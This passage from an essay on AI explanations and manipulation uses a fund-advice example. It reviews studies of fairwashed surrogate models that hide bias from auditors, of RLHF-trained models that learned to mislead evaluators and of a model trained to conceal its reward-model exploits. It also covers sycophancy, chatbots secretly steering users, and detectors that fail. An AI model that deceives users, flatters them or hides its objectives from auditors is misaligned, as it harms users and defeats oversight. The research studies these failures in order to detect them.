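She may not find out later either. With a steady 5% return, she would see after five years that she had 592 euros less than she expected. But real returns vary. If a fund's yearly return typically strays 15 percentage points from its long-run average, its average over five years typically strays by

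$$\frac{15}{\sqrt{5}} \approx 6.7$$

points, and nobody would notice a shortfall of one point a year.

### Surrogates that make an unfair model look fair

Some providers might create this combination on purpose. *Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) defines its title term as promoting the false perception that a model respects ethical values. It describes a hypothetical company that uses an unfair model and fears an audit. The company finds a simple surrogate that agrees with the model in most cases but treats groups more equally, and presents it as the explanation. A rejected applicant wants to know whether the company treated her fairly, but the company chose the explanation to avoid liability.

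They measure unfairness as the gap between two groups' rates of favourable predictions:

$$|P(\hat{y}=1 \mid s=1) - P(\hat{y}=1 \mid s=0)|$$

Here $\hat{y}=1$ is a favourable prediction and $s$ is the group. On US census data, a model that predicted people's incomes had a gap of 0.13 between men and women. The best surrogate had a gap of 0.058 and agreed with the model on 90.8% of people. An auditing tool that orders features by influence ranked gender second for the original model and last for the surrogate. On criminal records, the racial gap fell from 0.17 to 0.080, but the surrogate agreed with the model only 74.8% of the time, which might make an auditor suspicious.

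High agreement is weak protection because a surrogate can hide a gap in approval rates by differing from the bank on only a few people. Suppose a bank approves 50 of 100 men and 37 of 100 women. A surrogate that also approves 13 of the women the bank rejected, but otherwise copies every decision, has no gap and still agrees with the bank on 187 of the 200 applicants, or 93.5%.

A company can do the same with explanations of individual decisions. Aïvodji and colleagues tested rejected women in the census data and, for each one, found a simple model that also rejected her but showed no gap between men and women among people similar to her. Such an explanation is consistent with what she knows about her own case. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* points out that she loses the chance to contest an unfair decision.

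*Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021) concluded that such surrogates would be difficult to detect in practice, although the 2019 ones fitted slightly less well on people outside the group they were built to explain, which might have helped auditors. It reported that surrogates can also rationalise later decisions about new people, and that the technique carries over to other models. The 2019 experiments used public data sets, so they show that a company could use the technique but are not evidence that any has.

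### Explanations that argue for wrong answers

In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) tested how much more convincing a false verdict becomes when a false explanation accompanies it. Their 1,192 participants rated 20 statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). They then saw an AI system's verdict on each statement and could revise their rating. About half of the verdicts were deliberately wrong. Some participants saw only "This is true" or "This is false", while others also saw a reason written by GPT-3, an early language model.

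The main results come from the 589 people who rated news headlines. A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding an explanation increased these effects by another 0.32 and 0.72 points respectively, so the explanation accounted for about 30% of the total in both cases.

Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. Danry and colleagues suggest that novelty and emotional content may be responsible. Another possibility is that people who already believe a true headline have little room to raise their rating when the system agrees with them. The researchers did not preregister the comparison between deceptive and honest explanations, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison with bare verdicts.

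People who scored well on a test of reflective thinking were not significantly better protected. Participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about a headline were slightly more likely to believe a false one when it came with a deceptive explanation. Participants believed false headlines somewhat less when the explanation didn't logically support the verdict, but checking the logic wouldn't help Ana, because the swapped table does support buying A.

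One of the paper's sample trivia items marks the statement "The black box in a plane is black" as true and the correct reply, that the box is bright orange, as deceptive. This mistake is awkward in a study of false explanations, but it doesn't affect the main results.

A newer experiment used a stronger model and harder questions. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, gave 205 people 40 exam-style questions each, with an AI system's answer and explanation. Thirty of the answers were wrong. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and said what they based that rating on. In about 65% of cases they named the explanation.

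| Average trust (1–7) | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Trust based on the explanation | 4.59 | 4.53 |
| Trust based on own knowledge | 5.76 | 4.47 |
| Easy questions | 4.98 | 3.69 |
| Mathematics and logic | 4.98 | 3.95 |
| Biology, medicine and health | 4.76 | 5.10 |
| Business and management | 4.56 | 5.07 |

People who relied on the explanation could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones. In medicine and business, participants trusted the wrong answers more than the right ones. Wrong explanations kept the most trust when they read like neutral expert advice, and generally kept less when they used flattery or emotional appeals. A reviewer who looks for pushy language may therefore miss the most dangerous explanations.

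The near-equal scores in the first row may be misleading because participants named the basis of their trust after reading the explanation. Those who spotted an error may have credited their own knowledge and been counted in a different row. Across all the questions, participants trusted right answers about 0.37 points more than wrong ones. The experiment also had no wrong answers without explanations, so we can't use it to measure how much the explanations added, as we can with the headline study. Participants also had nothing at stake when they rated their trust. Someone investing 10,000 euros might check more carefully, or might rely even more on advice that sounds expert.

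### Models trained on approval

In both experiments, researchers had a model defend wrong answers, but training might produce the same behavior without anyone asking for it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge a model's outputs, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their judgements, and developers train the first model to get high scores from the reward model. If people approve of convincing mistakes, training can reward the model for making them.

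*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on questions about long stories and on programming problems. For the stories, 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide which of two answers was correct after reading the model's argument for one of them. For the programs, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether the code worked. The researchers counted how often the evaluators were wrong before and after the model's training.

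| Task | Error rate before | Error rate after | Change in approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general reward model | 40.8% | 48.2% | +9.4 points |
| Stories, task-specific reward model | 42.9% | 58.5% | +6.0 points |
| Programming | 31.3% | 45.7% | +14.3 points |

The answers themselves barely became more accurate. With the task-specific reward model, the evaluators did worse than chance. After training, the model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Some of its faulty programs passed every test the evaluators wrote. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) treats the result as a real-world demonstration of what a badly specified reward can do.

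A later reanalysis casts serious doubt on that reading. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, found that the training software had cut the stories so short that about 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable. The model being trained usually couldn't find the right answer, and the reward model, which never saw the stories, couldn't recognise it, so training could reward little except sounding right. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original setup, the trained models chose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

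They then used a newer model, gave both models the full stories and made some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward while becoming less accurate. When they cut the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance, but the original pattern didn't return, so the cuts can't be the whole explanation. The original result looks fragile, but they retested only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the study with human evaluators. The programming result may be more robust, although the software also cut off about a third of those problems.

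The original team replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a LessWrong post. They argued that such cuts are common in popular training software. They also said they withheld the stories from the reward model because real evaluators don't have time to check long texts.

The critics seem right that these error rates don't show what well-run training does. But the flawed setup resembles the situation of many providers, where the people who approve an explanation can't see the evidence that would settle whether it is true. For example, the provider might train Ana's assistant on ratings that customers give on the day they buy, when they don't yet know how much money they will have in five years. Because the assistant earns approval for sounding right, it could learn to give a false explanation and pursue a different goal at the same time.

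Other evidence for this worry doesn't depend on the disputed experiment. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) measured how often people made poor decisions after talking to an AI assistant in a simulated marketplace. After RLHF, the harm associated with paltering (misleading people with true statements) nearly doubled, and paltering became the most harmful technique studied. Because the statements are true, this is better evidence of a changed goal than of false content. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that made the model extremely sycophantic. When a user claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet, it replied, "That's incredibly powerful." Chandna and colleagues accept that production systems have learned to mislead people, but attribute this to training on feedback from users rather than from hired evaluators.

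### Finding both failures

Checking the assistant's table against the funds' documents will show that the fees are swapped, but not why the assistant recommended A. A reviewer who checks the recommendation against Ana's goal needs fees from another source. If she uses the assistant's figures, she can miss the problem altogether, because A would be the better fund if the table were right.

Even when she finds the false fee, she doesn't know whether it caused the recommendation or was given to justify it. She can find out by asking for a new recommendation with the fee corrected, with the commission removed, and with both changes. The table applies if either a lower stated fee or a commission is enough to make the assistant choose A.

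| Why the assistant recommended A | Fee corrected | Commission removed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A data feed gave the wrong fees | B | A | B |
| It wanted the commission and invented the fees | A | B | B |
| The feed was wrong and it also wanted the commission | A | A | B |

In the last row, removing the commission doesn't change the recommendation, because the wrong fees still favour A. A reviewer who ran only that test would conclude that the commission had no influence. If she corrected the fees first, she would see that the assistant still recommended A, perhaps with a new argument about its experienced manager, and would know that something other than the fees was driving the choice.

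These tests have to run on the system that makes the decisions. If a company gives the auditor a fairwashed surrogate instead, changing an applicant's gender will show her only how the surrogate responds.

An explanation that passes a content check can make a changed goal harder to notice. Fan and colleagues propose that software check every number and citation in an explanation and label each one "verified" or "unverifiable", though they haven't tested this. This would catch the swapped fees. But a "verified" label beside "Fund A earned 5% a year before fees" would be accurate, and might make Ana trust a bad recommendation more.

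Asking the assistant what it is trying to achieve is not a reliable check either, because a model can learn to hide its objective. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, released a model trained to exploit flaws in reward models while concealing that it does so. Because researchers know what this model is hiding, they can use it to test whether an audit works, but success on it may not carry over to ordinary models. Wen and colleagues tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It worked almost perfectly on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but did little better than guessing on Wen and colleagues' own model, which was trained for approval. One possible reason is that the second model had no internal sign that its answers were wrong.

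## Whether users can reconstruct their own reasons

A reviewer who can't trust the assistant's account of its aims could question Ana instead. Carli and colleagues describe a difference between persuaded and manipulated people that should show in her answers. A persuaded person has kept track of how she decided, so she could retrace the decision if asked and would recognise its reasons as her own, whether she followed the advice, ignored it or did the opposite. A manipulated person may be unable to do this, even if her choice was rational.

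This proposal distinguishes manipulation from irrationality. People often act on moods or on beliefs for which they have no evidence, even when nobody has manipulated them. A manipulator can also lead someone to a perfectly rational choice. According to Carli and colleagues, manipulation impairs the person's awareness of the process that led to the choice.

### Paternity of choice

Carli and colleagues want explanations to protect "paternity of choice", a person's ability to recognise herself as the author of a decision that affects her life because it rests on reasons that make sense to her, given her psychology, culture and experience. These reasons may be rational, "sub-rational" or merely emotional. Suppose fund B holds tobacco shares, and Ana buys a slightly more expensive fund because her father died of lung cancer. She loses 30 euros and has no financial reason for the choice, but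 it is clearly her own because her reason makes sense to her.

They prefer this idea to the traditional legal picture of autonomy, in which a rational decision-maker pursues her own interests optimally and proves it by consenting. They consider this perfectly rational person a myth, because biases, education and cultural background all change how people understand the information they consent to. Carli and Calvaresi later add that people form their opinions largely through subconscious processes in which emotions play a decisive role. Protecting only this mythical person benefits providers, who can print every fee, collect a signature and declare that Ana has decided autonomously.

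Paternity of choice demands much less self-knowledge, and perhaps too little. Carli and colleagues accept that people don't fully understand what drives them. They suggest that being aware of a choice may mean knowing that outside forces condition everyone, and still finding a personal reason to act in line with them. But a manipulated person can find a personal reason too. The photographs of pensioners in unheated flats appeal to Ana's fear of poverty, which makes sense given her history. If finding such a reason were enough, the criterion would not rule out the photographs.

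### Three conditions

It helps to split the test into three conditions:

1. **Stating:** she can give reasons for her choice.
2. **Cause:** those reasons actually moved her.
3. **Endorsement:** she would still stand by them after learning how they arose.

Carli and colleagues don't distinguish between whether users can state their reasons, whether those reasons caused the decision, and whether users endorse them. "Retracing" a decision seems to require the first two, while recognising the reasons as one's own is closer to endorsement. The distinction matters because some influences fail only one of these conditions.

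| How Ana came to buy | She can state her reasons | Those reasons moved her | She would stand by them |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fair fee comparison led her to B | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A table with swapped fees led her to A | Yes | Yes | No |
| Daily messages wore her down until she bought A | Yes | Yes | No |
| A photo of a happy couple tipped her towards A, but she credits its manager | Yes | No | Probably not |
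| A fair comparison led her to B, but she has forgotten it | No | Yes, at the time | Yes, once reminded |

The swapped table is the clearest manipulation here, yet Ana can fully retrace her decision: she bought A because its fee looked lower. A test that checked only whether she could retrace it would therefore clear the provider. Only the endorsement test detects the lie. It also identifies the daily messages as manipulative, even though they hide nothing.

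The opposite problem arises when Ana has forgotten the comparison. Most people can't say two years later why they chose one fund over another, and forgetting isn't evidence against the adviser. A fair test would let Ana reread the conversation before she answers.

### Standing by a desire and its history

The endorsement condition has a long history in philosophy. In a 1971 paper on freedom of the will, Harry Frankfurt distinguished between wanting something and wanting that desire to be the one that moves you. He imagined two drug addicts. One is content to act on his craving, while the other wants to resist it and takes the drug against his own will. Similarly, Ana might buy a fund because the assistant appealed to her vanity, but wish that vanity hadn't influenced her.

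Frankfurt was writing about freedom, not manipulation, and his account has a problem when someone else shapes the higher desire too. The assistant could convince Ana that successful investors trust their instincts, then appeal to her instincts. She would now approve of being moved in that way. Frankfurt held that it doesn't matter how a person came to identify with her desires, so he can't object to the assistant's earlier influence on her.

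Gerald Dworkin, who developed a similar account of autonomy in the 1970s, added a requirement he called procedural independence. A person's approval of her desires counts only if nobody has subverted the reflection behind it, for example by deceiving or manipulating her. This rules out Ana's planted approval. But it is circular as a test for manipulation, because we would have to know which influences are manipulative before we could tell whether her approval counts.

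In 1991, John Christman proposed a way around the circle that relies on the person's own judgment of how a desire developed, rather than on a list of bad influences drawn up in advance. Roughly, a desire is autonomous if she didn't resist its development, or wouldn't have resisted had she paid attention to it, provided that she reflects with minimal rationality and without deceiving herself.

But people can reject a process and keep its result. A pianist may think her parents wronged her by forcing her to practise, and still love the piano. Christman later changed the question to whether she would feel alienated from the desire in light of its history, and the pianist would not. For AI explanations, it seems best to ask both whether users object to the process and whether they reject its result. If the assistant got Ana to buy fund B by lying that fund A was about to close, she can be glad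 she owns B and still object to the lie, and her satisfaction shouldn't cancel that objection.

### People invent reasons easily

All of this assumes that people can report their reasons accurately, but *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, collected evidence that they often can't. In one experiment, 52 shoppers picked the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None of them mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when asked directly, almost all denied that it could have mattered.

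In another experiment, students memorised pairs of words and then named products. Those who had learned "ocean" and "moon" were more likely to name Tide as a detergent. Across several such cues, the share of students giving the expected answer rose from 10% to 20%. Students explained their choice of Tide by saying that it was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it.

Nisbett and Wilson argued that people explain their choices using their theories about what usually causes such choices. As evidence, they noted that outsiders who had only heard an experiment described tended to guess the same causes that participants reported. On this view, people correctly identify the cause of a choice when it is also a plausible one. Ana will probably mention fund B's low fee if that was why she chose it. If she chose fund A because it was at the top of the screen, she will probably credit its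 manager instead.

Critics have questioned the stocking study. If shoppers looked from left to right and kept the latest pair unless an earlier one seemed better, they never weighed position as such, and their denials that it influenced them were partly true. But they were still wrong about the pairs differing in quality, because the stockings were identical.

In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. They then handed participants the chosen photograph and asked them to explain their choice. In three of the 15 rounds, the researchers used sleight of hand to give them the rejected photograph instead. Participants noticed the swap immediately in only 13% of these rounds, and in no more than 26% when all the suspicions they voiced later are included.

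The rest defended a choice they hadn't made. One man said he liked the woman's earrings, although the woman he had actually picked wore none. The researchers found no significant difference between these explanations and those for genuine choices in how emotional, specific or certain they were. Most people who had noticed nothing also believed they would have noticed such a trick.

A later experiment found the same effect with moral opinions, which matter more to people than strangers' faces. In 2012, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg gave 160 people a survey and secretly reversed the meaning of two statements after participants had rated them. When asked to explain their answers, 69% of them accepted at least one of the reversals.

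These experiments undermine different parts of the test. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers gave reasons that hadn't produced their choices, so being able to state a reason is poor evidence that it caused the choice. In what Johansson and Hall called choice blindness, participants recognised reasons as their own for a decision they had never made, so the feeling of ownership is unreliable too. An interviewer who asked Ana, "Do these reasons feel like yours?" would learn very little from a yes. Neither experiment shows what people would endorse once they knew about the trick, and the man might well withdraw his remark about the earrings.

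### Writing with a biased assistant

AI writing assistants can change people's views without their noticing, a blindness similar to that seen in card-trick experiments. In a study published in *Science Advances* in March 2026, people wrote short essays on contested subjects such as the death penalty and genetically modified organisms while an AI system offered biased completions of their sentences. Their views shifted in the direction of the bias. Scientific American reports that participants tended not to notice either the bias or the change in their thinking. Most called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to The Transmitter.

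To find out how this happens, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, interviewed 19 people who had just written about whether social media is good for society. An older language model told to take one side had suggested text whenever they paused for a second or two. The researchers then played back each session, showing every suggestion and what the writer did with it.

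People normally start by searching their memory for something to say. Here, writers saw a suggestion first and judged whether they agreed with it, which was an easy test for a suggestion to pass. One writer had planned to focus on the benefits of social media but accepted a series of criticisms because they "weren't wrong". Another started accepting sentences without reading them to the end. Writers often reworded the suggestions they accepted, which made the text sound like them, but they usually kept the central idea.

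The writers felt in control throughout because they could delete anything. One denied any influence, saying that "in the end I chose not to use some of its suggestions". But writers couldn't choose which ideas the model offered. In 1,291 sessions that Bhat and colleagues analysed separately, seeing suggestions on a topic strongly predicted that the topic would appear in the essay, even after they allowed for text that writers had accepted directly, so a suggestion could influence an essay even when the writer rejected its wording.

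These writers could state reasons, and many of the reasons were true, but they were wrong about why those reasons, and not others, had come to mind. This weakens the cause condition more subtly than the stockings example did. Fake news may have convinced the writer that social media does harm, so the reason did move him, but the assistant had led him to think about fake news in the first place.

The playback helped some of them to see this. One said, "I can see that I have deviated from my original neutral stance", and added that this was fine. But the researchers revealed the assistant's instructions only after the interview, so the writer had approved of the shift without knowing that someone had arranged it. People watching a replay may also infer the influence from the screen, as any observer would, rather than remember it. That may be an advantage for a user who wants the truth, since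 the experiments on invented reasons suggest that a recording is more reliable than memory.

### Asking what would have happened

The test can still be useful despite these results if it is based on what people would have done otherwise, rather than on what they remember. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Alan Strudler's view that it is manipulation to change someone's behaviour through a chain of events that works "only because the person is unaware of that chain". He offers this as a sufficient condition, not a full definition, since nagging can be manipulative even when the person is aware of it. We can test for this condition by making people aware of the chain and seeing whether it still changes their behaviour.

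For the cause condition, a provider can compare customers instead of interviewing them. Suppose it randomly shows 1,000 customers the photo of the happy couple and leaves it out for another 1,000. Fund A sells to 400 of those who saw the photo and 220 of those who didn't. If the photo put nobody off, the number of buyers who would not have bought without it is about

$$1{,}000 \times (0.40 - 0.22) = 180$$

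If only 20 of the 400 buyers mention the photo when asked for their reasons, at least 160 have left out something that decided their purchase. The provider can't tell which buyers these are, so this method is more useful for reviewing the explanation than for resolving a dispute about one customer.

The obvious way to test endorsement is to tell people how the assistant influenced them and see whether they change their minds. The *Science Advances* study did something like this, and participants' attitudes still shifted. Scientific American quotes co-author Mor Naaman: "We told people before, and after, to be careful". The result is awkward because, if keeping an opinion after learning about the bias counts as endorsement, the assistant persuaded these people rather than manipulated them.

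That conclusion seems too quick, because telling someone that suggestions were one-sided doesn't give her the missing arguments. The writer who had meant to praise social media would need to hear the benefits again before his final opinion could count as considered. People can also keep an opinion after the evidence for it is gone, simply because they are used to it.

A better experiment would give two groups the same information in different ways. One group would write with the biased assistant, then learn about the bias and read the missing arguments. The other would see both sides from the start. If their opinions still differed on average, the difference couldn't come from the content of the arguments, because both groups would have read the same ones. Researchers could then tell the first group about this difference and ask whether they accept it. This resembles Tarsney's semi-ideal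 conditions, but it also asks users to judge the influence.

The counterfactual version therefore keeps what is valuable in Carli and colleagues' proposal but is less simple. A persuaded user is one who would stand by her reasons if she knew how they reached her and what the provider had left out. She doesn't have to work this out alone, and her confidence that she already has is weak evidence either way.

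### Explanations that leave a trail

If users can't reliably reconstruct their reasons from memory, a system can at least keep the material they would need. Carli and colleagues make three suggestions that would help.

Carli and colleagues want explanations to respond to the user's questions rather than her profile. This would also leave a useful record. If Ana asks, "Why not fund B?", her question is kept with the answer, so she can see later what she wanted to know and whether she found out. Carli and colleagues also regard this approach as an implicit guarantee that the reasons are genuine. That seems optimistic, because the writing assistant responded only to what people had just typed and still supplied their ideas.

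Each recommendation should have its own explanation, tied to that recommendation's purpose. Suppose the assistant tells Ana to buy fund A, switch her bank and take out insurance, and explains all three with "This plan gives you security and growth." She can't tell which part of the sentence supports buying the fund. Carli and colleagues add that bundling makes it harder to trace harm back to a particular piece of advice. However, separate explanations make the text longer, and ten of them may be so tedious that Ana reads none.

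An explanation should start with the information that most affects safety, money and free choice, because people pay less attention as it goes on. Carli and colleagues propose identifying that information through an assessment that links each right at stake to the explanation that would protect it, then ranks the explanations the way courts rank competing rights. This is more than a choice between two funds needs, where it would be enough to put the fees and the commission in the opening sentence. Any order, including a good one, influences people without their noticing, as with the stockings. The argument for putting fees first is that Ana would approve of the rule if she knew about it.

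Petrocchi and colleagues propose attaching notes, which they call explanatory metadata, to each answer from a language model. They sketch software that records signals while the model answers, including which words in the question carried the most weight, how confident the model was, which of the provider's rules applied, and which alternative answers it did not choose. Separate modules would turn these records into justifications, causal explanations, warnings about uncertainty, and notes on how the model interpreted the question and how different wording would have changed its answer.

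The software also saves the whole record in a log. The log and the notes on wording and alternatives are probably the most useful parts for reconstruction. If Ana learned that asking for "a safe fund" had produced one list and that asking for "a cheap fund" would have produced another, she would know something about her decision that she could not have learned through introspection.

The treatment of the provider's rules is less reassuring. In one example, a tutoring chatbot that must not give away homework answers tells a student, "Let's work through this together." This conveys the point of the rule without disclosing the system's configuration. That is harmless for a tutor, but a provider could use the same method to paraphrase "Recommend partner funds" as "I focus on funds we know well", and Ana would have a record that misleads her. The software also collects a user profile, which is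 hard to reconcile with the earlier advice to adapt to the interaction, although Davide Calvaresi co-wrote both papers.

Petrocchi and colleagues have so far only planned their evaluation, in which they will ask users how far they trust the explanations and compare the quality of decisions made with and without them. Decision quality is a sensible measure, but trust is not, at least for this purpose, because writers trusted the biased suggestions too. Asking users afterwards which reasons came from the system, and comparing their answers with the log, would be more informative.

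### Labels during the conversation

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) reports a larger test of one aid, DISARM, a chat interface that labels manipulative tactics during the conversation. The 488 participants each asked a chatbot for advice on one of eight topics. The chatbot had secret instructions to steer them towards something harmful, such as high-risk decisions for someone asking how to manage money. Only half of the participants saw the labels.

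After the third reply, the interface warned these users that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a tag marked each manipulative reply as emotional, cognitive or social pressure. A click highlighted the manipulative phrase, named the tactic, and explained how it might influence the reader and what hidden aim it might serve. A summary counted the tactics across the conversation.

Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. On average, they moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's goal without labels and 3.3 points with labels, a reduction of 78%. With labels, they also trusted the chatbot's intentions less (3.5 out of 7, against 5.0 without). Their intention to act on its advice was also lower with labels, but the difference was smaller.

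The group that the chatbot had pushed further on average and the group that the labels had protected both became about 11 points more certain of their opinions, on another scale from 0 to 100. This is one more reason not to take a user's certainty as a sign that she knows her own reasons.

The contrast with the failed warnings about autocomplete is encouraging. Unlike a general warning, a tag marks the specific sentence that calls for caution. In interviews during the design stage, one person said the tags explained "the feeling that it was trying to push me, but I didn't know how". However, the two studies used different tasks, and the DISARM experiment had no group that received only the opening warning, so we can't tell which part of the interface caused the effect. Some participants may also have reported smaller shifts because they had just read that the chatbot was manipulative. And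 since nobody talked to an honest chatbot, we don't know whether the labels would make people reject good advice too.

Seeing a tactic didn't always lead people to resist it. Users shown labels carried on without pushing back in 40.5% of their 1,927 messages, disputed the content of the advice in 28.4%, and confronted the chatbot's motives in only 4.6%. Those who pushed back less tended to move further towards the chatbot's goal, although they may have pushed back less because they were easier to persuade.

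The main obstacle to using DISARM elsewhere is the source of its labels. The experimental chatbot planned each reply before writing it, choosing at most one tactic and one hidden aim, and the interface copied the labels from this plan. When the researchers had a language model identify tactics from the text alone, it agreed with human judges hardly more than by chance, scoring 0.01 to 0.11 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The two human judges scored only 0.35 to 0.49 with each other. A provider that wrote manipulative instructions could produce the labels but would hardly want to, and if the manipulation comes from training, there may be no written plan to copy.

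DISARM's experiment measured how far participants' beliefs moved, but not whether they could explain the change. The researchers asked every participant whether their opinion had changed and why, and, before revealing the hidden aim, what they thought the chatbot had been trying to achieve. Comparing those answers with the chatbot's plans would test almost directly whether users can reconstruct their reasons, but the paper leaves the answers out of its formal analysis.

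## How laws, developers' rules and tests apply the distinction

Laws against manipulation rely on things regulators can check from outside, such as the technique a system uses and the harm it does, because they can't interview every customer to find out whether she recognises her reasons as her own. In Europe the most important of these laws is the European Union's AI Act. Its Article 5(1)(a) bans some manipulative systems, and a company that breaks the ban risks a fine of up to 35 million euros or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

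### The EU's ban on harmful manipulation

The ban applies to anyone who markets or uses an AI system that:

1. uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques
2. has the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour
3. does this by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they would not otherwise have decided
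4. causes significant harm as a result, or is reasonably likely to.

A system that lacks any one of these elements is outside the ban. The European Commission interprets each element in its *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* (February 2025). The guidelines are not binding, according to the Commission's announcement, *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025), so the EU Court of Justice could interpret the article differently.

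The Commission's examples of subliminal techniques include images that flash by too quickly to notice and misdirection, where drawing attention to some content makes people overlook other content. A screen with fund A's return in the headline and its fee in the eleventh row might qualify as misdirection. Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information with the aim or effect of deceiving people. Purposefully manipulative techniques are designed to influence behaviour in a way that undermines free choice. They count even if the person notices the attempt but can't resist it, so the ban can apply to open nagging, which Susser and colleagues' definition leaves out.

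Despite the word "purposefully", no human has to intend the manipulation. The Commission cites Carroll and colleagues, who say a system can pick up manipulative techniques from its training data, and adds that a system can also learn them by gaming human feedback. But it exempts incidental manipulative behaviour if the company took suitable precautions. A similar exception for language models that make things up is most likely to apply if the provider has told users about the system's limitations, built in safeguards, and kept the system out of sensitive areas such as health and elections. These exceptions handle honest mistakes, such as a mistyped fee, better than Carli and colleagues' three cases do.

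The third element sets a high standard, because the Commission says an informed decision requires understanding the available options, the risks and benefits of each, and the possible effects of the AI system on one's own behaviour. Ana lacks that understanding if she hears only that fund A earned 5% a year before fees. The Commission also borrows from consumer law, where the Court of Justice has held that even accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts the consumer's decision.

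Authorities normally judge the effect on an average person, who is reasonably well informed and observant. A provider could argue that such a person would look up the fee, but the Court of Justice accepted in a 2024 ruling that cognitive biases can impair even an average consumer's decisions. If the manipulation is tailored to one person, authorities may instead judge the effect on that person. They could do so for Ana if the provider chose the photographs of pensioners in unheated flats because she had mentioned her fear of a poor old age.

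### Significant harm

Most manipulative explanations will probably fall outside the ban because they don't do enough harm. Ana, for example, loses 592 euros, or about 4.7% of what she would have had after five years. The Commission recommends considering the severity, duration and reversibility of the harm, the number of people affected and their vulnerability, but it sets no minimum financial loss. Its example of financial harm is a chatbot that offers fraudulent products, which is much worse than an expensive fund.

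If 100,000 customers lose 592 euros each, they lose 59.2 million euros together. The Commission considers the number of victims relevant, but it also writes that the effects on individuals should be material and significant in each case. A provider that takes a little from many people may therefore stay within the law. The Commission wants authorities to interpret the bans narrowly because they carry the highest fines. That is reasonable for such large fines, but it makes Article 5(1)(a) a poor general definition of manipulation.

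The article has applied since 2 February 2025, and the rules on penalties since 2 August 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reports that the Commission concluded in May 2026 that it was too early to assess how the bans were working. Amendments adopted in 2026 add a ban on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images without consent, but don't postpone the ban on manipulation.

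### Lawful persuasion

The ban doesn't apply to lawful persuasion, which the Commission distinguishes from manipulation. Persuasion may appeal to emotions as well as reason, but the system should explain its objectives and how it works, provide relevant and accurate information, and help the person evaluate it. Persuasion aligns the interests of both sides, while manipulation is mostly covert and often benefits the manipulator at the person's expense.

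Consent can also make a difference. In one of the Commission's examples, a system that uses subliminal techniques to teach people a foreign language faster isn't manipulative if it operates openly and they are free to refuse it. This fits better with the view that what matters is whether the learner stands by the influence once she knows about it than with the view that manipulation bypasses reason, since the technique bypasses reason whether or not she has agreed to it.

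In another example, a therapeutic chatbot uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. The Commission places it outside the ban because the discomfort is temporary and the health benefits outweigh it. This reasoning addresses harm, not whether the chatbot manipulates the smokers. Many philosophers would say that it does, and that the benefit may justify the manipulation.

The Commission also treats compliance with other laws as a sign of persuasion. Compliance is evidence of persuasion but does not define it, because an assistant can follow every data protection rule and still hide that it earns a commission.

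The Commission's description of persuasion is demanding and the ban is narrow, so a lot of influence fits neither. "Buy A, because it earned 5% a year before fees" doesn't explain the system's objectives or help Ana evaluate anything, so it is hardly persuasion in the Commission's sense. But if the harm isn't significant, it isn't prohibited manipulation either.

Consumer law covers much of this gap. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits misleading and aggressive practices that are likely to make an average consumer make a decision she wouldn't otherwise have made, and it doesn't require significant harm. If Ana complained, this would probably be her better argument. The AI Act, however, also protects people who aren't buying anything, such as voters.

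### The right to an explanation

The law also gives some people a right to an explanation. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people subject to certain automated decisions to meaningful information about the logic involved. In February 2025, the Court of Justice ruled on what that means in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused someone a contract costing ten euros a month because an automated assessment found that the customer wasn't creditworthy.

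The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their personal data. The word "actually" means that the explanation must be faithful, so a plausible justification that had nothing to do with the assessment would not be enough. The explanation must also be concise and intelligible, so a company can't meet its duty by handing over a complex formula or a description of every step. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is a kind of counterfactual explanation. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the authority or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

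A counterfactual can meet much of this standard and still be cherry-picked. In an example from Hinns and colleagues, a rejected loan applicant uses her GDPR rights and learns that she would have got the loan with more income and two more years of work. She isn't told that she would also have got it if she were a man. She could argue that the lender concealed a principle the model actually applied, but only if she already suspected this, and the explanation gives her no reason to.

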